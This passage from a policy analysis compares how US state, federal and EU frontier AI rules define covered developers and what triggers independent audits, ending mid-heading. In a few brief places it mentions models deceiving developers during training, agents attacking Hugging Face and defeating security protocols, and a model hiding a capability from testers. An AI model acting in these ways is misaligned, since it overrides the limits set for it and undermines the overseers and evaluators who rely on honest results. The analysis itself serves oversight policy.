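Some laws cover companies based on their size rather than their individual products. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more closely than smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a similar rule for AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

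### The case for covering the developer

Some of the dangers of frontier AI have little to do with the properties of any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. Or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Rules about how a company handles its models would not address either failure.

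Other risks come from combining models with each other, or with a company's staff and software. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological threats and a much weaker model that knows how to make them. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, but the two together could be dangerous. A hundred small models working together could also be as risky as one large model, even if each falls below a compute threshold. When a company uses an unreleased model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the company's staff and other software.

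A company threshold is also harder to avoid by redesigning a model. Under California's SB 53, a developer that stops every training run at 9.9×10^25 operations never becomes a frontier developer. To stay below a spending threshold, it would have to reduce its total research spending.

If the threshold applied to the company, regulators would no longer need to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report any major decision it took between those dates.

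They compare AI with banking and contrast it with medicine. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after shipping it, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The banking comparison fits models that customers use through the developer's servers, but it fits downloadable models less well because the developer has no control over the copies.

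Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company threshold to need fewer updates, since companies and their budgets change more slowly than models. But budgets have changed quickly. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at about $1 billion every nine days. Even if the same companies stay in the lead, a fixed dollar threshold will cover more of the companies behind them as budgets grow.

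### The objections of California's experts

Three weeks before that paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues had advised California that generic developer-level thresholds seemed "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They gave three reasons:

- Small organisations can build influential and possibly dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.
- Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by conventional measures such as head count.
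- A test of the whole business can cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

The second and third objections are about the choice of measure. A test of AI research spending would cover a laboratory with few employees but not a supermarket chain with a small AI team. Such a test is consistent with the experts' warning, which was against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. They also thought an exemption based on head count or revenue might suit a law meant to encourage start-ups.

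The DeepSeek objection applies to any company threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, but reply that the leading companies would still create risks of their own, such as models that deceive their developers during training, and would still need special rules. If only a few companies behind the frontier posed a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, a second company threshold might cover them. If many did, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those remaining risks.

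Their reply justifies special rules for the largest developers, but it does not show that a company threshold is enough to prevent catastrophes. Better training methods keep lowering the cost of building a model with a given dangerous ability, so more and more developers without billion-dollar budgets will be able to build one.

### Which measure of the company?

| Measure | What it does well | Where it fails |
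|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Appears in ordinary accounts | Misses well-funded laboratories with few sales; counts income unrelated to AI |
| Spending on training compute | Tracks investment in large models | Leaves out staff and other research costs; hard to calculate when a company owns its chips |
| AI research spending | Covers laboratories before they have products | Depends on how a company divides its costs |
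| Number of users | Shows how many people depend on a model | Is zero before release; nobody can count the users of a downloadable model |

Revenue is the easiest company measure to check and the least connected to frontier AI. Research spending is a better guide to who is building the most advanced models, but officials would have to examine how a company classifies its costs. The same chips may serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, and the same engineers may work on both. A company could lower its total by labelling more of this work as serving customers, or by moving research to models below the law's compute threshold. Critics have found this weakness in the $1 billion test in California's SB 27.

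The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on securing and evaluating AI as research spending, so a company just below the Act's threshold could stay there by cutting safety tests. Excluding safety work would remove that incentive but would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

User numbers suit laws about wide dependence on a service. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are a poor measure for a law that also aims to prevent accidents inside a laboratory.

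A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several measures. A company would meet its size test by satisfying any two of four conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products

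A threshold based on valuation and capital raised could cover a laboratory with no sales, without any dispute over research costs, and would not cover a supermarket chain because of its grocery revenue. But a private company's valuation can change with investors' moods, so a company could move in or out of coverage without changing its research.

### California's route from revenue to research spending

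At the start of summer 2025, SB 53 had a compute threshold but no test of company size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an amendment that added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to exempt smaller start-ups. The figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, one of the companies the law would cover, had published nine days before the hearing.

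The committee presented the amendment as a response to the experts' warning that compute alone was an imperfect basis for coverage. But the same experts had also warned against customary company measures, and revenue is one.

By September, legislators had raised the minimum to $500 million, which left fewer developers subject to the full set of duties. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made to address opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the experts' passage on DeepSeek and argued that the revenue test left out small developers of dangerous models.

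Legislators also created the lighter tier at this stage, so the change did not reduce every company's duties. A developer with $50 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the July version, but under the September version it had to publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents. A developer with $300 million in revenue went from full duties to these lighter ones.

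AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, returns to the $100 million figure but applies it to a company's annual spending on frontier AI research and development. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says companies above that line have the resources to meet the strongest requirements. That assumption is reasonable for a company that still has investors' money in the bank, but less reasonable for one that has nearly run out.

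The table applies each version to four invented cases. The last column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion.

| Company | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as passed | AB 1 | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $30 million in revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending and a model at 2×10^26 | Not covered | Lighter tier | Heavier tier | Covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue, $400 million in research spending and an unreleased model at 1.5×10^26 | Not covered | Lighter tier | Heavier tier | Not covered |
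| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue, $50 million in research spending and one model at 3×10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Lighter tier | Not covered |
| The same retailer with one older model at 1.2×10^26 | Covered | Heavier tier | Lighter tier | Not covered |

The two laboratories show why the choice of measure matters more than the dollar figure. A revenue test is meant to protect small companies, but few of them can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $100 million at the rate of xAI's Grok 4. At that compute level, the test mainly gives lighter duties to well-funded laboratories that have not yet sold much. It will protect more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

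AB 1's spending test would rarely matter for a company training a model that large, because the run alone would bring the company's spending for the year to about $100 million. The test would matter more for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, where a run costs $10 million to $100 million, and for companies such as the retailer that trained a large model once and then cut back. Even in that range, many specialist developers would spend enough to be in the heavier tier. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the smaller Chinese developers, each spent well over $100 million on research compute in a year.

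Some critics see special rules for large developers as a way for those companies to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz expects this complaint about AB 1 and rejects it, because the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories and would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Affiliates and corporate structure

A company could try to avoid any financial threshold by splitting into smaller companies. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which it defines as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries.

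Investors are harder to classify. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, writes that affiliates could include major investors. Under the statutory definition, an investor counts only if it controls the company. A fund with a 10 percent stake and no special voting rights probably would not count, while one that can appoint most of the board probably would. If a car company gave up control of a laboratory by selling most of its stake, the laboratory could drop to the lighter tier without changing its research. Under a spending test, the sale would not change the laboratory's tier because the research budget would still belong to the laboratory.

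A spending test has the opposite weakness, since a company might split its research between two subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law can deal with this. American courts can already disregard the separation between companies in some cases, and banking and labour law have tests for treating related businesses as one. With so few companies at the frontier, they expect such a split to be obvious.

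### Start-ups that adapt a large model

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2×10^26 operations and spends $2 million removing its safety training. The start-up would be far below any of the financial thresholds discussed here. The compute test in SB 53 would probably not cover it either, because it has not used enough compute of its own.

The trade groups wanted SB 53 to state that the original developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. That would be fair to a developer that cannot control what others do with its weights, but unless the start-up had a matching duty, no company would be legally responsible for assessing the modified model. A company threshold cannot solve this problem, because modifying a model costs so little that a company too small to meet the threshold can do it.

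### Foreign developers

A revenue or spending test can apply to foreign and domestic companies on the same terms, but California would struggle to check the accounts of a private company in China. Officials could more easily test a model the company had released. If the company has no office or customers in the state and only publishes its models' weights, California may also have little power to enforce a penalty.

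The proposed ballot initiative avoids many of these cases with a location test. It would cover companies that do their frontier research mainly in California or have at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. The state could inspect and penalise such companies. But the initiative would not cover a foreign developer with only a few sales staff in San Francisco, however many Californians used its model.

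### Companies that never release a model

SB 53 covers a company from the start of a training run, whether or not it releases the model. But the lighter tier's main disclosure duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others. A laboratory with no revenue that uses its model only internally would have to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state, because that duty applies only to the heavier tier.

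This gap is serious because risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for regulating developers. AB 1 would largely close it by requiring risk assessments before internal use and placing well-funded laboratories in the heavier tier regardless of their sales. A company that kept its research spending below $100 million would still avoid the evaluators the state would assign to larger developers.

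### What combined tests leave out

The American laws all combine a compute test for the model with a financial test for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think combining the two kinds of test could be a sensible intermediate step. The model test excludes banks and retailers that are only experimenting with AI, and the company test puts the most expensive duties on developers that can probably afford them.

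Requiring both tests also exempts a company that fails either one from some or all of the law's duties. A rich company with only small models has no duties, even if it runs thousands of them together. A company with a large model and little revenue has only light duties. A rule covering any company that meets either test would bring both companies fully within the law. It would still miss a small company with a small but dangerous model, such as one trained only on biological data.

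Even a company that meets both tests may have models that its safety duties don't cover. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework for its frontier models, so the framework need not cover a distilled model trained with 10^24 operations. Lawmakers could keep the combined test and extend the framework to every model the company trains or uses. The law would then cover both models in Ball and Ramakrishnan's biology example, even if only one was above the compute threshold.

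A proposal published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, would require every frontier developer to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation. The rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could adjust companies' duties faster than a legislature could, but someone would first have to define a frontier developer to determine who its members are. California has not settled that question either. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that would shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

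## What triggers an independent audit under current laws and bills?

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of frontier AI developers, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. Bills in New York, California and Congress would add similar requirements. Nearly all of them use company size to decide who needs an audit, then require audits on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the company's models have done since the last one.

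Lawmakers could also tie an audit to an event. The table sorts the current laws and bills by trigger, and some appear more than once because they combine two triggers.

| Trigger | What sets off the outside check | Laws and bills that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A company passes a test of size or trains a covered model | SB 1047 (vetoed), Illinois SB 315, New York S. 10373, Great American AI Act draft, FRONTIER Act, California AB 1 |
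| Calendar | A set period has passed | Yearly: SB 1047, SB 315, S. 10373, FRONTIER Act. Every six months: Great American AI Act draft |
| Step in a model's life | Training, internal use, release or a major change | EU Code of Practice, Vietnam's AI law |
| Capability finding | Tests show a dangerous ability | None directly |
| Incident | Something goes wrong | None automatically |
| Official's order | A regulator decides that it wants a check | EU AI Act |

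Under the American state laws, a developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify officials of a critical safety incident. But the developer writes the report and the notice itself, and neither a release nor an incident requires outside review.

### The audits that legislators dropped

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an auditor each year starting in 2026. It had no revenue test, so a single large training run could have made a company subject to the requirement. Auditors would have had to follow state regulations, and the attorney general could have read the full report on request. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly would have faced penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

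California's SB 53 originally included a milder audit requirement. Starting in 2030, a yearly audit would have checked whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists the removal of these audits among the changes legislators made to reduce opposition.

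New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks strongly influenced by industry.

By July 2026, California had not enacted an audit requirement for any kind of AI. Bills on medical AI and companion chatbots had lost their audit clauses. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. It based this on a letter in which business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". But the groups wrote the letter to oppose a bill that would regulate auditors, so the missing rules were probably not their only objection.

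### What Illinois requires

Illinois legislators kept the audit in SB 315. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Several technology trade groups opposed it, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

The duty applies only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. Each year, such a company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires it to:

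- write, publish and follow a safety framework
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

Levi et al. and the law firm Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The audit in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly is narrower, because incident reports, registration and whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would still look at how the company identifies and responds to safety incidents, since its framework must cover this.

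The auditor's report, which the lead auditor signs, must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff are responsible for carrying out the rules and have the power to do so.

None of this requires the auditor to test a model or judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with pathogens and to have two executives approve each release. The auditor can check that the tests took place and that both executives approved. The company would have kept its promise even if the tests were too easy.

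The audit therefore depends heavily on how the company words its framework. The NYU Stern center notes that some published frameworks contain vague commitments, for example that the company "may" consult outside experts. A company can hardly break such a promise, so an auditor has little to check.

#### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors, and the Act's penalty clause applies only to developers. The Act also does not set a waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job with the developer.

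Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has settled what these are for frontier AI. The trade groups argued that the duty was therefore premature. The NYU Stern center considers that argument weak, because auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare and the law gives them a reason to do so. The center suggests that the state publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one.

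The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may restrict how the auditor handles them, for instance by banning copies, limiting notes or requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it harder for an auditor to document a disputed finding. The access clause mentions materials but does not mention the models themselves or interviews with staff.

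#### Who may read the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

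The developer makes these redactions itself, and officials have no clear right to see the redacted text. The Act gives them access to the report on request, but only "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's note, also finds no explicit right for any state body to read the full version. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public records requests. Legislators may therefore have expected officials to obtain some full reports, but they did not specify how.

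This is weaker than SB 1047. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a required test and the company redacts that passage as a trade secret, Illinois officials may have to sue to learn what it said.

A company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

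### How long a new developer could wait

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Suppose a company had $700 million in revenue in 2027 and starts its first training run above 10^26 operations on 15 March 2028. It qualifies that day, because Illinois counts a company as a frontier developer from the start of training. Its audit duty begins on 13 June.

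From that date, the company must "annually retain" an auditor. On a strict reading, it must hire one by 13 June, but a lenient reading allows the company to do so at any time in the following twelve months. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the table assumes the work takes six months.

| Event | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company starts training and qualifies | 15 March 2028 | 15 March 2028 |
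| Audit duty begins | 13 June 2028 | 13 June 2028 |
| Company hires an auditor | 13 June 2028 | 12 June 2029 |
| Auditor delivers the report | 13 December 2028 | 12 December 2029 |
| Last day to publish the redacted report | 12 January 2029 | 11 January 2030 |

On the strict reading, the public would first see an auditor's findings about ten months after the company qualified. On the lenient reading, it would take about 22 months. No clause requires the company to wait for the audit before releasing a model. If the company released its model on 1 August 2028, customers would have used it for at least four months before the auditor delivered a report.

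The 90 days apply only to the audit, so the company would still need a safety framework from the day it qualified and would have to publish its own report when it released the model.

For developers that qualify before 2028, Illinois's framework requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, the same day the audit duty begins for most of them. An auditor hired that week would have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine, although the companies already have frameworks under California's law.

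### California organises the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them audit requirements.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law's entry in a legislative database, a state agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or conducting any audit covered by the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

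Legislators loosened the independence rules before they passed the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at the company days after delivering the audit report, though the law's general ban on relationships that impair objectivity might cover an obvious trade of a favourable report for a job.

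SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, a more specialised group that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating these organizations, according to *SB 813*, an August copy of the bill on the tracker GovBuddy.

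The two laws partly address the business groups' complaint that nobody regulates AI auditors, but they may come too late for Illinois, where the first audits could take place a year before California's registry has to open. Virginia is at an earlier stage. A new law there, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a system of verification organizations would be feasible, according to DLA Piper.

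### New York's S. 10373

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would restore a yearly audit to the RAISE Act. The bill would amend the Act's definitions section, which had not changed by mid-November.

Like Illinois, New York would apply the duty to large frontier developers and let them choose the auditor at first. The bill calls this person a third-party verifier. Besides checking whether the company has followed its framework, the verifier would examine three matters that the Illinois Act does not list:

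- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can judge compliance
- whether the company's redactions in its published documents are lawful
- whether its statements to the public or officials conflict with the verifier's findings

The clarity check would expose the vague promises that an Illinois auditor can do little with. The redaction check would let someone who has seen the redacted text say whether the company had a valid reason to hide it.

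Officials would also have a clear right to inspect the unredacted report. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary within 60 days of completing the report, and the company would then have 15 days to link to it.

From 1 January 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the audits. The state would have to write the accreditation rules by 1 July 2028 and could use them to bar a verifier's staff from joining a frontier developer for a time afterwards.

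The bill has no 90-day allowance and no delayed start for the audits. It would take effect 30 days after becoming law or 30 days after the RAISE Act takes effect, whichever is later. The earliest possible date is therefore 31 January 2027, eleven months before the audit duty begins in Illinois. As in Illinois, the bill sets no deadline for completing an audit.

### Two schedules for Congress

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, has the shortest audit cycle of these texts. According to the California committee's July analysis, it would require a large frontier developer to retain a licensed verification organization every six months. The organization would check compliance and assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. It would have timely access to staff and unredacted documents.

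A federal centre would license these organizations, receive their results and refer problems to the attorney general. It could also suspend or revoke a licence, which would give auditors a reason to avoid careless reports.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would require large frontier developers to have a yearly compliance audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Very large frontier developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed organization, which could see unredacted records at any time.

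The continuing assessment goes further than an Illinois audit because the organization would have to decide whether the company's safeguards make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This is difficult to judge because it requires weighing, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of mass deaths, and two competent organizations could easily reach different answers.

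If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. In this part of the bill, the company's size triggers the outside assessment, and a finding of danger during the assessment can lead to a government order.

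The bill would impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that was 30 days late with an audit could owe $30 million. Illinois would seek at most $1 million for a first failure.

Passing the bill could also end the Illinois regime before it produced much evidence. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits of frontier developers, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws the clause targets. Separately, the Illinois agency can designate a federal regime with equivalent incident reporting and audits, and a developer can then comply with the state Act by following the federal rules.

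### AB 1's evaluators inside the company

Under California's AB 1, the state would embed evaluators in every company whose research spending exceeds the bill's threshold. They would be present continuously instead of visiting periodically.

Because the state would assign the evaluators, a company could not pick the most lenient firm or drop one whose findings it disliked. Illinois bans payments that depend on an audit's result, but a company there can still hire a different auditor the following year.

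An evaluator embedded at a company could also notice problems that a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct from records. If the company begins using a new model for its own research in February, the embedded evaluator could ask questions then, while an auditor who arrives in November would see the documents that staff chose to keep. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. In its summary of the bill, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan does not say how long evaluators would serve or what access they would have.

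AB 1 requires developers to assess a model's risks before using it internally and before releasing it. These assessments are not audits, because the developer would carry them out itself. In a large company, though, an embedded evaluator might be able to examine them before the company decides whether to release the model.

### Release as the trigger in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to making a model's release the trigger. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluations are part of the risk assessment the company must finish before putting the model on the European market.

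The code, published in July 2025, has two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier model. This could apply to a small model distilled from a larger one that outsiders have already tested. A company can also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

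The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it weakens the duty when demand for them is highest. If five developers planned releases in the same month and only three qualified teams were free, two models could reach the market without an outside evaluation.

These evaluations examine the model, while the Illinois audit examines the company. A European evaluator might discover that a model can design a cyberattack but never learn that managers ignored the safety team, while an Illinois auditor might learn about the managers but not about the model's ability.

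The code is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not require outside evaluators. Under Article 92, however, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Officials can therefore respond to new evidence without waiting for a fixed date, if they have enough staff to notice it.

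The EU already requires audits on a regular schedule for other technology companies. Cooley notes that the Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Vietnam's AI law instead requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. Because that law selects systems by risk category, a small medical tool could need an audit while a very large general-purpose model might not.

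### After an incident or an alarming test

None of the American laws or bills compared here automatically requires an audit after an incident. If an Illinois developer lost control of a model one month after its yearly audit, it might have to notify the state within 72 hours, but the next audit could still be eleven months away. The state has no express power to order one sooner.

Many incidents might not even have to be reported. Under the Illinois and California definitions, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count without any injury. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face met California's threshold. AB 1 would extend the definition to cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if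 lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also let the state issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Evaluators already inside the company could then start examining the cause at once.

Dangerous capabilities can also trigger an outside check, though less directly, through the developer's own framework. California and Illinois both require a large developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A company could promise to call in outside testers whenever a model scores above a certain level in biology. That promise would be binding because the company must follow its framework, and in Illinois the yearly auditor would check that it had. But the company decides whether to make the promise, and it can later withdraw it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

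### Does a compute threshold ever trigger an audit by itself?

None of these texts compels an independent audit solely because a model crosses a compute threshold. Each requires something else as well.

| Law or bill | Compute figure | What else must be true before an outside check is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost more than $100 million |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | No audit duty |
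| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for audits | No audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, then a wait of up to 90 days |
| New York S. 10373 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
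| EU Code of Practice | 10^25, as a presumption | The developer has signed the code, plans to release the model and has no exception |

SB 1047 came closest to triggering an audit by compute alone. At the cost per operation of xAI's Grok 4, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so most models that passed the bill's compute test at that price would also have passed its cost test. As computing became cheaper, more models would have passed the compute test but not the cost test.

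The European code has no company-size threshold, so a small signatory could need an outside evaluation to release a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless it rebutted the presumption that the model poses systemic risk.

Pending bills with spending thresholds tie audits more closely to compute than those with revenue thresholds. A laboratory with $100 million in yearly revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and not need an audit in Illinois. That run would cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per operation. That spending alone would roughly meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold and would be about ten times AB 1's.

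## What should trigger an audit, and how deep should it go?

Proposals for auditing frontier developers differ on what should trigger an audit. A model's scale could trigger one automatically. Scale could instead determine only which models get tested, and auditors would then examine those with worrying results. Some researchers want an audit after every serious incident, and others want evaluators to work inside the company all the time. The proposals also differ in depth, since people use "audit" for both a short check of one model and the work of a standing team that can read everything.

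### An audit at a set scale

Belfield suggests that a compute threshold should trigger an audit before a large training run. The advantage is that no one has to judge whether an audit is needed. The developer can tell from its own plans that it will be audited, and the regulator needs no evidence of danger.

There is also a case for making audits compulsory rather than voluntary. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditing will always cost something. If only some companies take part, the careful ones pay for audits while the public is still exposed to risks from the rest.

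California's government has proposed the widest version. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, cites AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The state's Government Operations Agency then consulted four outside experts and wrote recommendations, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

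Taken literally, "all AI companies" covers far more firms than any frontier law does, including a two-person firm that adapts a chatbot for dentists. Legislators would have to narrow the group or require much lighter checks for most of these companies. They may start soon, since Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office.

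### Screening in stages

Heim and Koessler and California's 2025 expert group all see compute as a cheap first filter. A staged system would build on that by using compute to decide which models to evaluate, and the evaluation results to decide which to audit. Audits, the most expensive step, would then apply to the fewest models.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 200 models, of which 10 have a dangerous ability. A compute filter selects 60 models, including 9 of the 10. Evaluators test all 60. Their tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones.

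The tests flag 8.1 of the 9 dangerous models and 5.1 of the 51 harmless ones, so about 13 models go to audit. About 2 dangerous models go unaudited, because the filter excludes 1 and the tests miss 0.9.

If all 60 models went straight to audit, and auditors recognised every dangerous model they examined, only 1 dangerous model would go undetected. The 47 extra audits would catch 0.9 more dangerous models, or about 52 audits for each one. That many audits might be justified if a missed model could help start a pandemic, but not if it could only write convincing spam.

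Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Models sent to audit | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| Tests wrongly flag 30 percent of harmless models | 23.4 | 1.9 |
| Filter selects 120 models, still with 9 of the 10 | 19.2 | 1.9 |
| Tests catch only 60 percent of dangerous models | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| Filter includes only 6 of the 10 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
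| No filter, so evaluators test all 200 | 28 | 1 |

False alarms and a wider filter add audits but don't change how many dangerous models escape. The share of dangerous models caught by both the filter and the tests matters most, and it equals the filter's catch rate multiplied by the tests'. A drop from 90 to 60 percent in either rate more than doubles the misses. It also reduces the number of audits, so a regulator whose system was failing would see a lighter workload and might think that models were getting safer.

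The filter's catch rate is the harder of the two to monitor, because distillation and better training methods keep moving capable models below a fixed compute threshold, and nobody tests the models the filter excludes. A regulator could test a random sample of them. If the filter had missed 4 of the 10, testing 35 of the 140 excluded models would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one, but it would increase the evaluators' work by more than half.

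Testing each model twice would help less than if the two tests were independent, because a model that recognises one test and hides its ability would probably do the same on the other. Two independent tests that each catch 90 percent of cases would together miss only 1 percent.

### After an incident

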